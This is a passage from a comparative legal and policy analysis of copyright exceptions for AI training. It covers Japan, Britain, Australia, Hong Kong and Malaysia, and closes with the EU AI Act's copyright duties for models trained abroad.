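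Some experts reject the whole approach to mixed purposes, arguing that the statute itself names data analysis as a non-enjoyment use, so anyone who copies for analysis qualifies. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* describes a milder minority view, under which the main purpose decides. The subcommittee's position fits the rest of the Act better, because Article 47-5 separately allows small outputs of analysed works under stricter conditions. Those conditions would matter little if Article 30-4 already covered copying for output.

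### Paid datasets

According to Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works*, the proviso on unreasonable prejudice depends largely on whether the use conflicts with the owner's present market for the work or obstructs a future one. The clearest case is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception does not cover a developer who copies it without paying, because the developer is taking what the owner sells.

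The subcommittee extended this to two harder cases. In the first, a newspaper shows articles on its website and also sells the same material, organised for analysis, through an API, which lets software request data. A developer who scrapes the website to avoid the fee may lose the exception if the copied articles include the original expression of the database. In the second, the newspaper does not yet sell such a database, but its technical barriers against AI crawlers and its past licensing suggest that it plans to. A developer who bypasses those barriers and collects articles in bulk may also lose the exception.

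Ueno reads both examples narrowly. The database must show creativity in the selection or arrangement of its contents, and the owner must have organised it for analysis, so offering an ordinary article archive for licensing is not enough. The developer must also have copied enough to reproduce that creative selection. Even then, the developer infringes copyright only in the database, not in the individual articles. The rule therefore doesn't protect a freelance journalist whose article a developer scraped along with thousands of others, though it might protect the newspaper.

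The agency has been more encouraging to owners in a checklist it published in July 2024, which K&L Gates' *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights* describes. According to Ueno, the agency says in the checklist that owners can legally prevent unauthorised training on works they publish online by selling a collection of those works as a training dataset. If this were right, any owner with a collection to sell would have nearly an opt-out. The advice is hard to reconcile with the subcommittee's statement that the proviso protects the database and not the works in it.

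### Training on one creator's style

A developer might train a model only on Studio Ghibli films and use it to produce large numbers of pictures that share the films' style but copy none of their images. Copyright does not protect style, so the pictures do not infringe. Members of the subcommittee disagreed about whether the training could still unreasonably prejudice the studio by replacing demand for its work.

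Most subcommittee members thought the proviso to Article 30-4 could not apply as long as the outputs do not share the films' original expression. A minority argued that the "interests" in the proviso need not be the same as the losses that infringement causes. This is the only minority view the subcommittee recorded in its main text. Ueno sides with the majority. Reverse engineering a program is lawful under Article 30-4, and nobody thinks it becomes unlawful because the engineer then writes a competing program that uses the same unprotected ideas. This is a good argument against protecting style through the proviso, but the proviso's wording is open enough for a court to disagree.

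The result changes if the developer wants the model to reproduce the creator's actual expression. AXIES, a Japanese association that promotes information technology in universities, lists such training in its copyright teaching material as a use that falls outside Article 30-4.

On this point, Israel's opinion is stricter than the majority view in Japan. The Israeli exclusion depends on competition with the author and can apply even if the model does not reproduce anything.

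### The newspapers' lawsuits over AI search

Japan's newspaper publishers have criticised Article 30-4 since 2023, but the largest of them have sued over answers to users more than over training. In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American company whose search engine composes answers from web pages, in the Tokyo District Court. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued it in the same court later that month. Each publisher claimed roughly 2.2 billion yen. All three allege that Perplexity copied their articles without permission and used them in its answers. Nikkei and the Asahi also allege that it ignored their robots.txt files.

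If Perplexity copied articles so that users could read their contents, Article 30-4 would be a weak defence under the subcommittee's reasoning. Article 47-5 is more promising. It allows providers of search or data analysis results to show parts of published works if the use is minor and incidental to the service. A plagiarism checker, for example, may display the passages that match a submitted essay. The subcommittee accepted that retrieval-augmented generation might also qualify. A short quotation beside a link is much like the plagiarism checker's display, but an answer that reproduces most of an article's expression would be hard to call minor.

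### Comparison with Singapore

| | Singapore | Israel | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Detailed statute, untested in court | General fair use with a non-binding opinion, untested in court | Statute with two open-ended limits and non-binding guidance |
| Opt-out | None; contract terms against analysis are void | None; bans in standard contracts may fail | None; selling a dataset for analysis gives some protection |
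| Commercial use | Allowed | Usually allowed, but the purpose counts in the fairness test | Allowed |
| What the government can change quickly | Official guidance | The opinion | The guidance and checklist |

Singapore offers the most certainty, because a developer can check most of its conditions before copying anything. In Japan a developer can be fairly sure about training a general model on the open web, but less sure about fine-tuning. In Israel even the basic permission depends on a court agreeing with the ministry.

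The governments of Singapore and Japan cannot repeal an exception without their legislatures, so a sudden reversal is unlikely. Officials and experts can still change how a developer understands its legal position without amending the statute, as they did in Japan. The *General Understanding* did not change Article 30-4, but a company that had read the article as covering all training would have had to reconsider its fine-tuning projects in 2024.

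### Does anything go?

The claim is closest to true for a company that trains a general model in Japan on pages scraped from the open web. Copyright owners cannot refuse, and the company does not have to show lawful access. Using a copy from a pirate site does not by itself take the company outside the exception, though in Singapore it may well do so. This freedom does not extend to paid datasets or to fine-tuning a model to reproduce expression, but a developer of a general model can avoid both.

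The company faces more risk when people use the model. In Japan, an output infringes if it is similar to a protected work and depends on it. The subcommittee would generally presume dependence if the model was trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of the work. A company that trains on everything can therefore rarely argue that a resemblance is a coincidence, unless technical safeguards keep the model from producing the works' expression.

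Israeli developers also have to consider privacy law. Shibolet's *Paying for AI Piracy*, another law firm's note, reports that a 2024 government report on the financial sector treated scraping as a possible privacy violation, as did the Privacy Protection Authority's draft guideline on AI. According to Legal 500, the draft, published in April 2025, would require developers to get consent from the people whose data they collect and to comply with the website's terms of use. If the authority adopted that rule unchanged, a website's ban on scraping could block the collection of pages containing personal data even if the ban were unenforceable as a contract term.

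## The argument that developers will leave, in Britain, Australia, Hong Kong and Malaysia

Governments rethinking their copyright laws often treat permissive countries as competitors. If developers can train wherever the law suits them, the argument goes, a strict country loses investment, and its authors gain nothing because developers copy their works abroad anyway. This argument has been loudest in Britain and Australia. Hong Kong and Malaysia proposed exceptions after other places had adopted them.

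### Britain's research exception and the abandoned plan of 2022

Britain has had a text-and-data-mining exception since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. Researchers must have lawful access to the works and acknowledge their sources where practicable.

The British government consulted on a wider exception from October 2021. It published its decision on 28 June 2022, together with the views of 61 respondents, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*. The new exception would allow mining for any purpose. Kirk and Shandler (2022), in *UK to Open Up Text and Data Mining*, report that developers would need lawful access, and Fieldfisher's *UK policy change for AI and IP* notes that copyright owners could not opt out. The change would have brought British law close to Singapore's.

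JD Supra's *UK re-considers proposed exception* describes how the Intellectual Property Office reconsidered the plan, and Parliament never received a bill. ChatGPT appeared five months after the announcement, which may explain why copyright owners took much more interest in the next attempt. That consultation drew 11,520 responses.

### The government makes the developers' case

The UK government made this argument itself in its consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024). Ministers wrote that leading developers did not train in Britain because its law was unclear, and trained instead in places "with clearer or more permissive rules". Those developers therefore owed British copyright owners nothing under British law, which bound only small British firms that could not afford to train overseas.

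The paper cited Singapore as a country with a broad exception, the United States as one that relies on fair use, and the EU as the precedent for the option ministers preferred. The government later published how much support each option had received.

| Option | What a commercial developer could train on in Britain | Support among respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Licensed works, with narrow exceptions | 10% |
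| Stronger copyright | Licensed works only | 81% |
| Broad exception | Any work it can lawfully access | Lowest of the four |
| Exception with opt-out (preferred) | Any such work that the owner has not reserved | 3% |

Many respondents used template letters from campaigning organisations, so the percentages reflect how well owners had organised and are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

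Developers mostly cited the United States as their example. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it could invest in the United States because of exceptions such as fair use, and that a similar British law would give companies the certainty they need before "investing billions of pounds". Anthropic also backed the broad exception, saying it would attract development and improve safety and competition. Google supported a modified opt-out.

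The Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British companies, made a better argument because it did not depend on anyone's promise to invest. It said that models "will still be trained on UK data" whether or not copyright owners opt out, and that the only difference is that Britain will miss the economic gains. The first claim is largely correct because copyright law is territorial. The second depends on developers choosing to train in Britain if the law allowed it, and the law is only one of the things they consider.

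Copyright owners gave several answers. UK Music said an opt-out reverses the principle that users of a work must get consent first. The British Copyright Council argued that both exceptions would break the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner. Others said licensing already works. Among members of the Independent Publishers' Guild, 39% had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it.

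The Publishers' Association responded to the argument that developers would leave by saying that a developer training abroad on works under British copyright infringes that copyright when it makes the model available in Britain. Other copyright owners wanted a market-access rule like the one in the EU's AI Act. Either approach would remove much of the reason to train abroad, since the developer would face British conditions wherever it trained.

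If opting out were easy, owners would withdraw most valuable works from the exception, and developers in Britain would still need licences for them. Several foundation model developers opposed the opt-out for this reason. OpenAI added that if owners could reserve works at any time, it would have to repeat its legal checks before each training run. Sony Music opposed the opt-out because owners would lose control of their works if opting out were hard, and the proposal would then in effect be the broad exception. The opt-out, which ministers had presented as a compromise, would therefore attract training only to the extent that it failed to protect owners.

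### Britain drops the opt-out

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and copyright became one of the main disputes. The government accepted reporting duties as part of a compromise over transparency, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026). The Act passed on 19 June 2025. Section 135 required an economic impact assessment. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, due within nine months (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). Section 137 required a progress statement in the meantime, which the government issued on 15 December 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026).

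According to the report, published on 18 March 2026, the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and ministers would not pursue the broad exception either, at least for now. The law stays as it is while officials gather evidence.

The British government became much less sure that copyright decides where developers train. In 2024 it had blamed unclear British law outright for developers training elsewhere. In 2026 it listed copyright alongside computing resources, energy costs, support for startups and the wider regulatory environment, and concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" for many firms. Any advantage from an exception would also depend on American litigation that Britain cannot influence. In the accompanying impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials could give only illustrative costs and benefits.

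This change of view affects who a reform should be for. Officials thought that large developers could keep relying on foreign law whatever Britain did, and that the firms most likely to rely on a British exception were small ones without the money or legal advice to train overseas. Many of these firms take a model built in America or China and fine-tune it for a particular task, often on specialist data. The report therefore discusses a narrower exception, such as one for scientific research, that could exclude models whose output competes with the works they were trained on. Such an exception would not bring the training of general models to Britain, and officials expected that training to stay in the United States.

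The government sided with the technology companies on models trained abroad and decided not to amend copyright law to cover them. It reasoned that some providers might otherwise withdraw from the British market or offer delayed or restricted versions, which would hurt the many businesses that build on these models. In the terms used earlier, Britain declined to raise r, the share of its legal cost that still applies when a model trained abroad is brought into the country. Warnings about lost business did not win developers an exception, but they helped protect them from a new restriction. The courts are left to decide what existing law requires of imported models, and Getty Images took its case against Stability AI to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

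Little has happened since March. More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, calling for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of creators' control over their works. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the review would appear. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas that the government had planned for the summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

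### Australia refuses, then reopens the question

Australia has no broad fair use defence, so copying works for training without a licence usually infringes copyright, as Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* explains. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, set out three options in a 2025 interim report: no change, measures to make licensing easier, and a new fair dealing exception that would cover TDM.

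Only the third caused an uproar. Dean Ormston, head of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, told a Senate inquiry that developers were holding up innovation themselves by refusing to use established licensing routes, according to the organisation's *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry*. On 26 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a TDM exception. The Productivity Commission then dropped the idea. Its final report backed licensing and recommended that the government monitor how the market develops, according to *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (Lagonsin, 2026). The government repeated its refusal in April 2026 in a reply to a Senate committee, reproduced in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

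By then the Australian government was also trying to attract developers. A brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), for a meeting on 18 February with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists "major investments" first among its aims. Officials also wanted to understand Anthropic's problems with Australian copyright and to hear what alternatives the company had explored outside the Copyright Act.

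The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reports that another briefing, written for the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, described Anthropic's proposed investment of US$15 billion in model development and data centres as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic wanted to know what it owed, particularly to the "long tail" of small owners whose works are hard to identify and license one by one, but had not asked for an outright exemption. Treasury officials were not fully persuaded. They noted that Anthropic's claim that training is fair use was unsettled even in America, where owners had brought an estimated 81 AI copyright lawsuits by February 2026.

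A developer that has signed deals with every large publisher still lacks permission for millions of blogs, photographs and forum posts. It does not necessarily need an exception to use them. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society may license works by people who are not its members, so the developer can pay one body for a whole category of works without having to identify each owner. Critics object that this also licenses the works of people who never agreed to it.

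The argument took a different form in Australia than in Britain. Hardly anyone could threaten to move frontier training out of Australia, so developers offered to bring it in. The Lawyer Mag's *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* reports that Anthropic was looking to put its second training base there. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes companies "dangling billions" in data centres and a governing party divided over the offer. Industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister Andrew Charlton seemed more receptive to the investment case, while Rowland and the arts minister, Tony Burke, seemed more protective of copyright owners. Independent senator David Pocock alleged that the cabinet was considering a carve-out in return for at least A$50 billion in data centres and about A$350 million a year for a creative fund.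 The government rejected his account.

On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said companies should not train AI on Australian work unless the artist controls its price and value, and added, "Anything less, is theft." AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) took this as a firm rejection of the developers' demands. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) was more cautious, noting that copyright reform remained unresolved.

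The caution proved justified in September, when Pocock tabled confidential consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two proposals in the slides. Under the first, a developer could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights companies. Under the second, it would sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

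Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this a TDM exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She is right about the default, since a creator who does nothing loses the power to refuse. The proposals differ from the EU's opt-out in that developers would have to pay some owners before they could start.

In the same week Ann O'Leary of OpenAI reportedly met Australian officials. She told *The Australian* that the company was not ready to discuss training its models locally if negotiations could not get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". Ormston replied that investment conditional on rewriting a country's property law "is not investment". He said that APRA AMCOS wanted training to happen in Australia under licence, and invited developers to say what they needed so that the two sides could negotiate a price. Eighteen media and creative organisations had made a similar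 point in May, citing working deals in news, music and publishing. These deals show that large catalogues can be licensed, but they do not make the long tail of works any easier to license.

Copyright owners then cited foreign laws too. In an open letter to Albanese on 19 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote that the plans would put Australia "out of step with the US", where unlimited use without negotiation is not allowed, and that opt-outs had failed in practice in Europe. They warned of a "race to the bottom". The next day, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) compared the Australian plan with Britain's retreat. Both sides can cite American law because US courts have not settled what fair use permits. Some British owners had said they would prefer fair use to an opt-out because they expected judges to read it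 narrowly.

Albanese's government has not published a bill. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creators' groups, wrote on 2 November that no legislative text existed, and accused Australia of reversing its position without any change in the facts. Later that month Anthropic told a parliamentary committee on AI that it understood ministers to be considering "some sort of conditional approval", similar to a statutory authorisation with conditions. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement and a warning from Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, that the plans could make Australia a copyright "tax haven".

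The comparison with tax havens is only partly apt. A company can book profits in a haven while doing very little there, but a developer would have to put its data and at least some of its computing in Australia to benefit from an exception. Ministers are hoping for this, so they might think a concession worth making.

### Hong Kong's opt-out proposal

Hong Kong has its own copyright law and about as many people as Israel or Singapore. Its government consulted for two months in 2024. The Standard's *Public backs copyright exemptions to boost AI development* reports 62 written submissions, 24 of them from copyright holders. Most of the other respondents supported an exception, including the technology industry, the legal sector and chambers of commerce.

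In February 2025 the Hong Kong government told legislators that it would go ahead with a text-and-data-mining exception. Other places already had such exceptions, according to LexBlog. The Standard's *AI exceptions set for copyright laws* reports that officials saw "a practical need" to cover both commercial and non-commercial use. *Hong Kong eyes bill on AI copyright exception* (Li, 2025) reports that they presented the exception as a way to develop the city's AI sector, over the objections of Sony Music and other media companies.

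The main safeguard is an opt-out. The Director of Intellectual Property, David Wong, explained in *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears* that owners could simply declare their refusal. This would be easier for a photographer than editing a robots.txt file, but harder for a developer, whose software would have to recognise refusals across millions of pages. The EU's machine-readable reservations favour the developer.

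Hong Kong's government promised a bill in the first half of 2025. None had appeared by the legislature's last regular meeting of that year, and officials had announced no new date, according to the University of Hong Kong's guide for researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception*. The delay suggests that the government felt little urgency about competing with Singapore. Copyright owners kept up their pressure, and in December the video industry association AVIA (2025) published a paper on the challenges of the proposed exception.

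### Malaysia considers its neighbour's model

On 3 July 2026, Malaysia's Intellectual Property Corporation opened a consultation on amending the Copyright Act 1987 (HHQ, *Proposed Amendments to Malaysia's Copyright Act 1987*). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on proposed Copyright Act 1987 reforms* (2026) calls rules for AI and TDM a "central pillar" of the reforms. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, describes the proposal as an exception based on either Japan's or Singapore's approach (ACT, 2026).

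The choice between Singapore's model and Japan's would matter to a Malaysian publisher, because only Singapore's requires lawful access and only Japan's gives some protection to a dataset sold for analysis. Neither offers a general opt-out.

The independent music publishers' forum IMPF (2026) asked the government to reject any broad exception and keep authors' exclusive rights over training. It also noted that the consultation contains policy objectives but no draft provisions, so the safeguards are still undecided. Ministers have sent mixed signals. According to Newswav's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the Copyright Act already covers both the works that go into AI systems and their output, and that the Intellectual Property Corporation should monitor more actively. An MP replied that Malaysia should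 not remain merely a market for other countries' AI.

### Whether anyone left

The argument that developers will leave has helped produce proposals for exceptions, but none of the four has enacted the exception it considered. The argument persuaded British ministers twice, in 2022 and 2024, and it probably explains why Australian ministers reopened a question they had closed. Australia is the place where it could still succeed.

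These debates have produced no documented case of a developer closing a training operation because a government refused an exception. The large firms told the British government that they already trained their foundation models elsewhere, usually in the United States, so they had no such training in Britain to move. Some companies have also trained overseas on licensed British datasets. A licence removes the copyright risk, so something other than copyright, such as computing or energy, must have drawn at least some of them abroad.

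Developers have invested in Australia under the law they complained about. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to become the first major customer of a new data centre from the local company NextDC. Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in September 2026, while the copyright question was still open, and The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) reports that the deal increased pressure on ministers to be careful. The company will reportedly lease part of an A$32 billion complex in Queensland that the local council has yet to approve.

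Information Age expects Anthropic to use the site to run its Claude models, and to train there only if the law changes. This fits what both companies have said, but the threat is narrower than it sounded. Answering users' questions does not require new copies of the training data, so copyright does not prevent companies from building data centres to run finished models. A government that mainly wants construction, power investment and jobs can get some of that without an exception.

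A developer's decision not to train in Australia is also weak evidence of copyright law's effect, because a company seeking a concession has a strong incentive to blame the law, whatever its real reason.

Singapore plays a smaller part in the argument that developers will leave than its reputation suggests. British officials modelled their broad exception on its statute, and Malaysia may copy it. But when British officials listed places where developers might lawfully train without a licence, they named the United States, the EU and Japan, and the companies themselves talked about America. The competitor lawmakers fear is the United States, whose courts have yet to decide whether training there is lawful.

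## The EU AI Act's copyright duties for models trained abroad

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A passage in the preamble extends this duty to models trained outside the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether the passage has any legal force. If it does, a developer that offers its models in the EU gains less by training in Singapore or Japan. British ministers decided in 2026 not to apply their own copyright conditions to models trained abroad.

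### Research mining and general mining

The AI Act refers back to the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Each member state must write the directive's rules into its own law, so the 27 national versions differ in detail. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, infers from the AI Act's preamble that EU lawmakers regarded the development of general-purpose models as involving text and data mining (*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, 2025).

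Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research. They must have lawful access to the works and store the copies securely. They may keep the copies for research, including to check results, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

Commercial developers rely on Article 4, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for any purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rights holders can exclude their works by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in a machine-readable form.

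The directive does not prescribe a format for reserving rights. A reservation can be attached to a location, like a robots.txt file that covers the pages of one website, or to the work itself, like metadata inside an image file. If someone reposts a photographer's picture on a forum, the robots.txt file on the photographer's site does not cover that copy, but the copy may still contain the metadata. The EU's intellectual property office found in 2025 that no single method had become standard.

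Courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam have considered whether a ban on text and data mining counts as machine-readable if it is written in ordinary sentences in a website's terms. Quintais doubts that it does for publicly accessible online content. It is also unclear whether a copyright owner can still opt out after a developer has copied the work. Both questions matter to a developer crawling billions of pages, because its software has to recognise every valid refusal.

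### Article 53 and recital 106

According to the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, lawmakers added copyright duties to the AI Act in the final stage of negotiations, amid growing concern about generative AI's effect on creators. The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

Article 53(1)(c) requires these providers to adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law. The policy must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, using state-of-the-art technologies. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that providers of open-source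 models must also publish the summary.

Firms that only scrape websites or compile datasets have no duties under Article 53, and companies that build an application on someone else's model generally have none either.

Article 53 does not mention where training takes place, but Recital 106 does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which lawmakers explain their aims. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. The training summary duty does not require this extension, because a provider can describe its data no matter where it copied them.

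The drafters wanted a "level playing field". Without the recital, a company that trained in Munich would have to leave out reserved pages or pay for them, while a rival that trained in Singapore could copy them for free and sell in the same market. In the earlier arbitrage condition, the recital is meant to raise r, the share of the cost that a developer still bears when it brings a model back.

### The Code of Practice

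Until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its copyright chapter (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out five measures for complying with Article 53(1)(c).

A signatory must write a copyright policy for all the general-purpose models it places on the EU market and make someone in the company responsible for it. Its crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must skip websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. They must also obey robots.txt files and recognise other machine-readable reservations that are technically workable and widely adopted.

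Signatories must also handle complaints from copyright owners and take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. A news site may fear losing its place in search results if it refuses AI training, but the chapter only "encourages" signatories with search engines to prevent that loss.

The crawling measures cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf, but not datasets that a third party scraped independently. The chapter leaves those datasets to EU copyright law, which may not apply to the developer's copies if the developer makes them only in Singapore.

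The chapter states that signing the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A developer that copies works in Germany can follow every measure and still lose a copyright case in a German court. Quintais warns that a court might also treat a failure to follow the Code's technical standards as evidence that the developer ignored an opt-out, in which case the Article 4 exception would not apply.

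The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must do more to show that they comply.

### Selling a model trained in Singapore

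Suppose a company in Singapore has scraped the open web there, relying on section 244 of the Copyright Act, and trained a chatbot model on the data. It now wants European customers.

A company that trains a model abroad first has to check whether the EU rules cover the model and from when. A model that can write, translate and answer questions is general-purpose, whether customers download it or use it through an online service. If the model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published*. Otherwise, it must comply as soon as it puts the model on the EU market.

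A company established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. It must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for businesses that build on the model. According to the checklist in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), free open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

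Writing the copyright policy is harder because the company has to compare what it did in Singapore with what the EU expects. The Code is the most detailed guide to those expectations.

| Practice | Singapore's law | The Code's copyright chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring robots.txt | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Bypassing a paywall | Loses the exception | Forbidden |
| Copying from pirate sites | Loses the exception if the developer knew, or in flagrant cases should have known | Forbidden for sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers |
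| Ignoring a written ban on AI training in website terms | Allowed, because the ban is void | Depends on whether the ban is a valid reservation |
| Producing infringing output | Ordinary infringement rules | Safeguards required in advance |

The paywall rule adds little to the company's obligations, since Singapore also requires lawful access, but the opt-out rule adds much more. If the company's crawler ignored robots.txt, the model has already been trained on works whose owners had opted out. Neither Article 53 nor the Code's copyright chapter sets out what a provider should do about such a model. The company could license those works, retrain without them, stay out of the EU market, or argue that the duty does not extend to copies made in Singapore. It is also unclear whether Article 53(1)(c) requires full compliance, reasonable efforts or only a formal policy.

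A company that plans ahead can respect opt-outs from its first crawl and avoid the problem. But it would then give up the main advantage of Singapore's exception over Germany's, the freedom to copy reserved pages. It could instead train separate models for Europe and for everywhere else, but it would have to pay for both training runs. The exception is therefore most useful to developers who do not plan to sell general-purpose models in Europe, or who expect EU regulators not to check their compliance.

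The company must also publish its training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. It may also help them outside Europe. Singapore has no comparable disclosure rule, but an author could use a summary that pointed to a pirate library as evidence in a Singaporean court, where the exception does not cover people who knowingly use pirated copies.

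### Whether a recital can create the duty

Quintais makes the most developed objection to recital 106 in a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank. Meta and Google funded the research, and Quintais states that it was academically independent. Both companies have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument relies on legal texts that anyone can check.

Under EU law, recitals explain a law's articles and cannot create rights or duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Because copyright is territorial, that law covers only copies made in the EU, so the policy does not have to cover copies made in Singapore or Japan. Recital 106 would therefore add a duty that the article does not contain. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) also notes this mismatch.

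Quintais also considers two ways of rescuing the recital. One, a version of *lex scraping*, is to apply the duty only if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Large websites, however, use content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages on servers around the world so they load faster. A crawler in Singapore may therefore receive a French newspaper's article from a server in Singapore. In *Wintersteiger*, the CJEU refused to base jurisdiction on a server whose location was uncertain, and the same difficulty would arise here.

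Another approach is to treat training and sale as a single process, since nobody could sell the model in Europe without the copying that produced it. Quintais replies that EU copyright law treats copying for mining separately from making a finished model available.

Breaching recital 106 would not infringe copyright and could at most lead to an administrative penalty under the AI Act. Quintais thinks even that would be unreasonable for a company that had obeyed the copyright law that applied where it trained its model.

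### The market-entry reply

Defenders of the recital, such as Giuseppe Abbamonte, regard it as a market-entry requirement. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. On this view, the EU is setting a condition for selling in Europe, as it does when it refuses unsafe toys that were legal where they were made, and is not applying its copyright law to copying in Singapore. A company that trained its model there would have infringed nothing and would owe European authors no damages, but it might have to change the model or keep it out of Europe.

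The toy comparison is imperfect because an unsafe toy can hurt a child in Europe, while a model trained on reserved pages may work exactly like one that wasn't. EU restrictions on goods from recently deforested land are a closer comparison, since they also concern how a product was made abroad. But lawmakers put those restrictions in binding articles, and they could have done the same here.

Article 2(1)(a) is binding, but it determines only who has duties under the Act, not which copies the copyright policy must cover. A court may use recital 106 to interpret Article 53(1)(c) if the article's wording leaves that point open. But if the wording already limits the policy to copies governed by EU copyright law, the recital contradicts the article, and the article prevails.

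The article's purpose supports applying the duty to models trained abroad. Large developers told the British government that they mostly train in the United States. If opt-outs mattered only for copying in the EU, the duty would mainly burden companies that train in Europe, creating the competitive disadvantage the drafters wanted to prevent. The objection is stronger on copyright itself. Nothing in the AI Act gives an author a copyright claim over copies made abroad, and the Code asks signatories to check national copyright law before acts "in the territory of the relevant Member State". The Code's crawling measures, though, have no geographical limit.

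No court has decided whether the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy covers copies made abroad. The German case *GEMA v Suno* and the CJEU's *Like Company* case raise the separate question of how far copyright law itself reaches.

### The Commission's powers and their use so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, so a developer with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A start-up with €10 million could in principle be fined more than its annual turnover. The threat of losing the European market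 may matter more to a large company than the fine.

Copyright owners cannot sue under the Act, but they can complain to the AI Office. According to DATUREX's *Recital 108*, a reprint of the official text, the office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without assessing that data work by work. The office could test whether a company's crawler obeys robots.txt, but an illustrator who wants to know whether the company copied a particular drawing will probably get no answer, and would receive no share of a fine.

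The office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Copyright is only one of the unit's subjects; the same provisions also cover cybersecurity and loss of control in the most advanced models.

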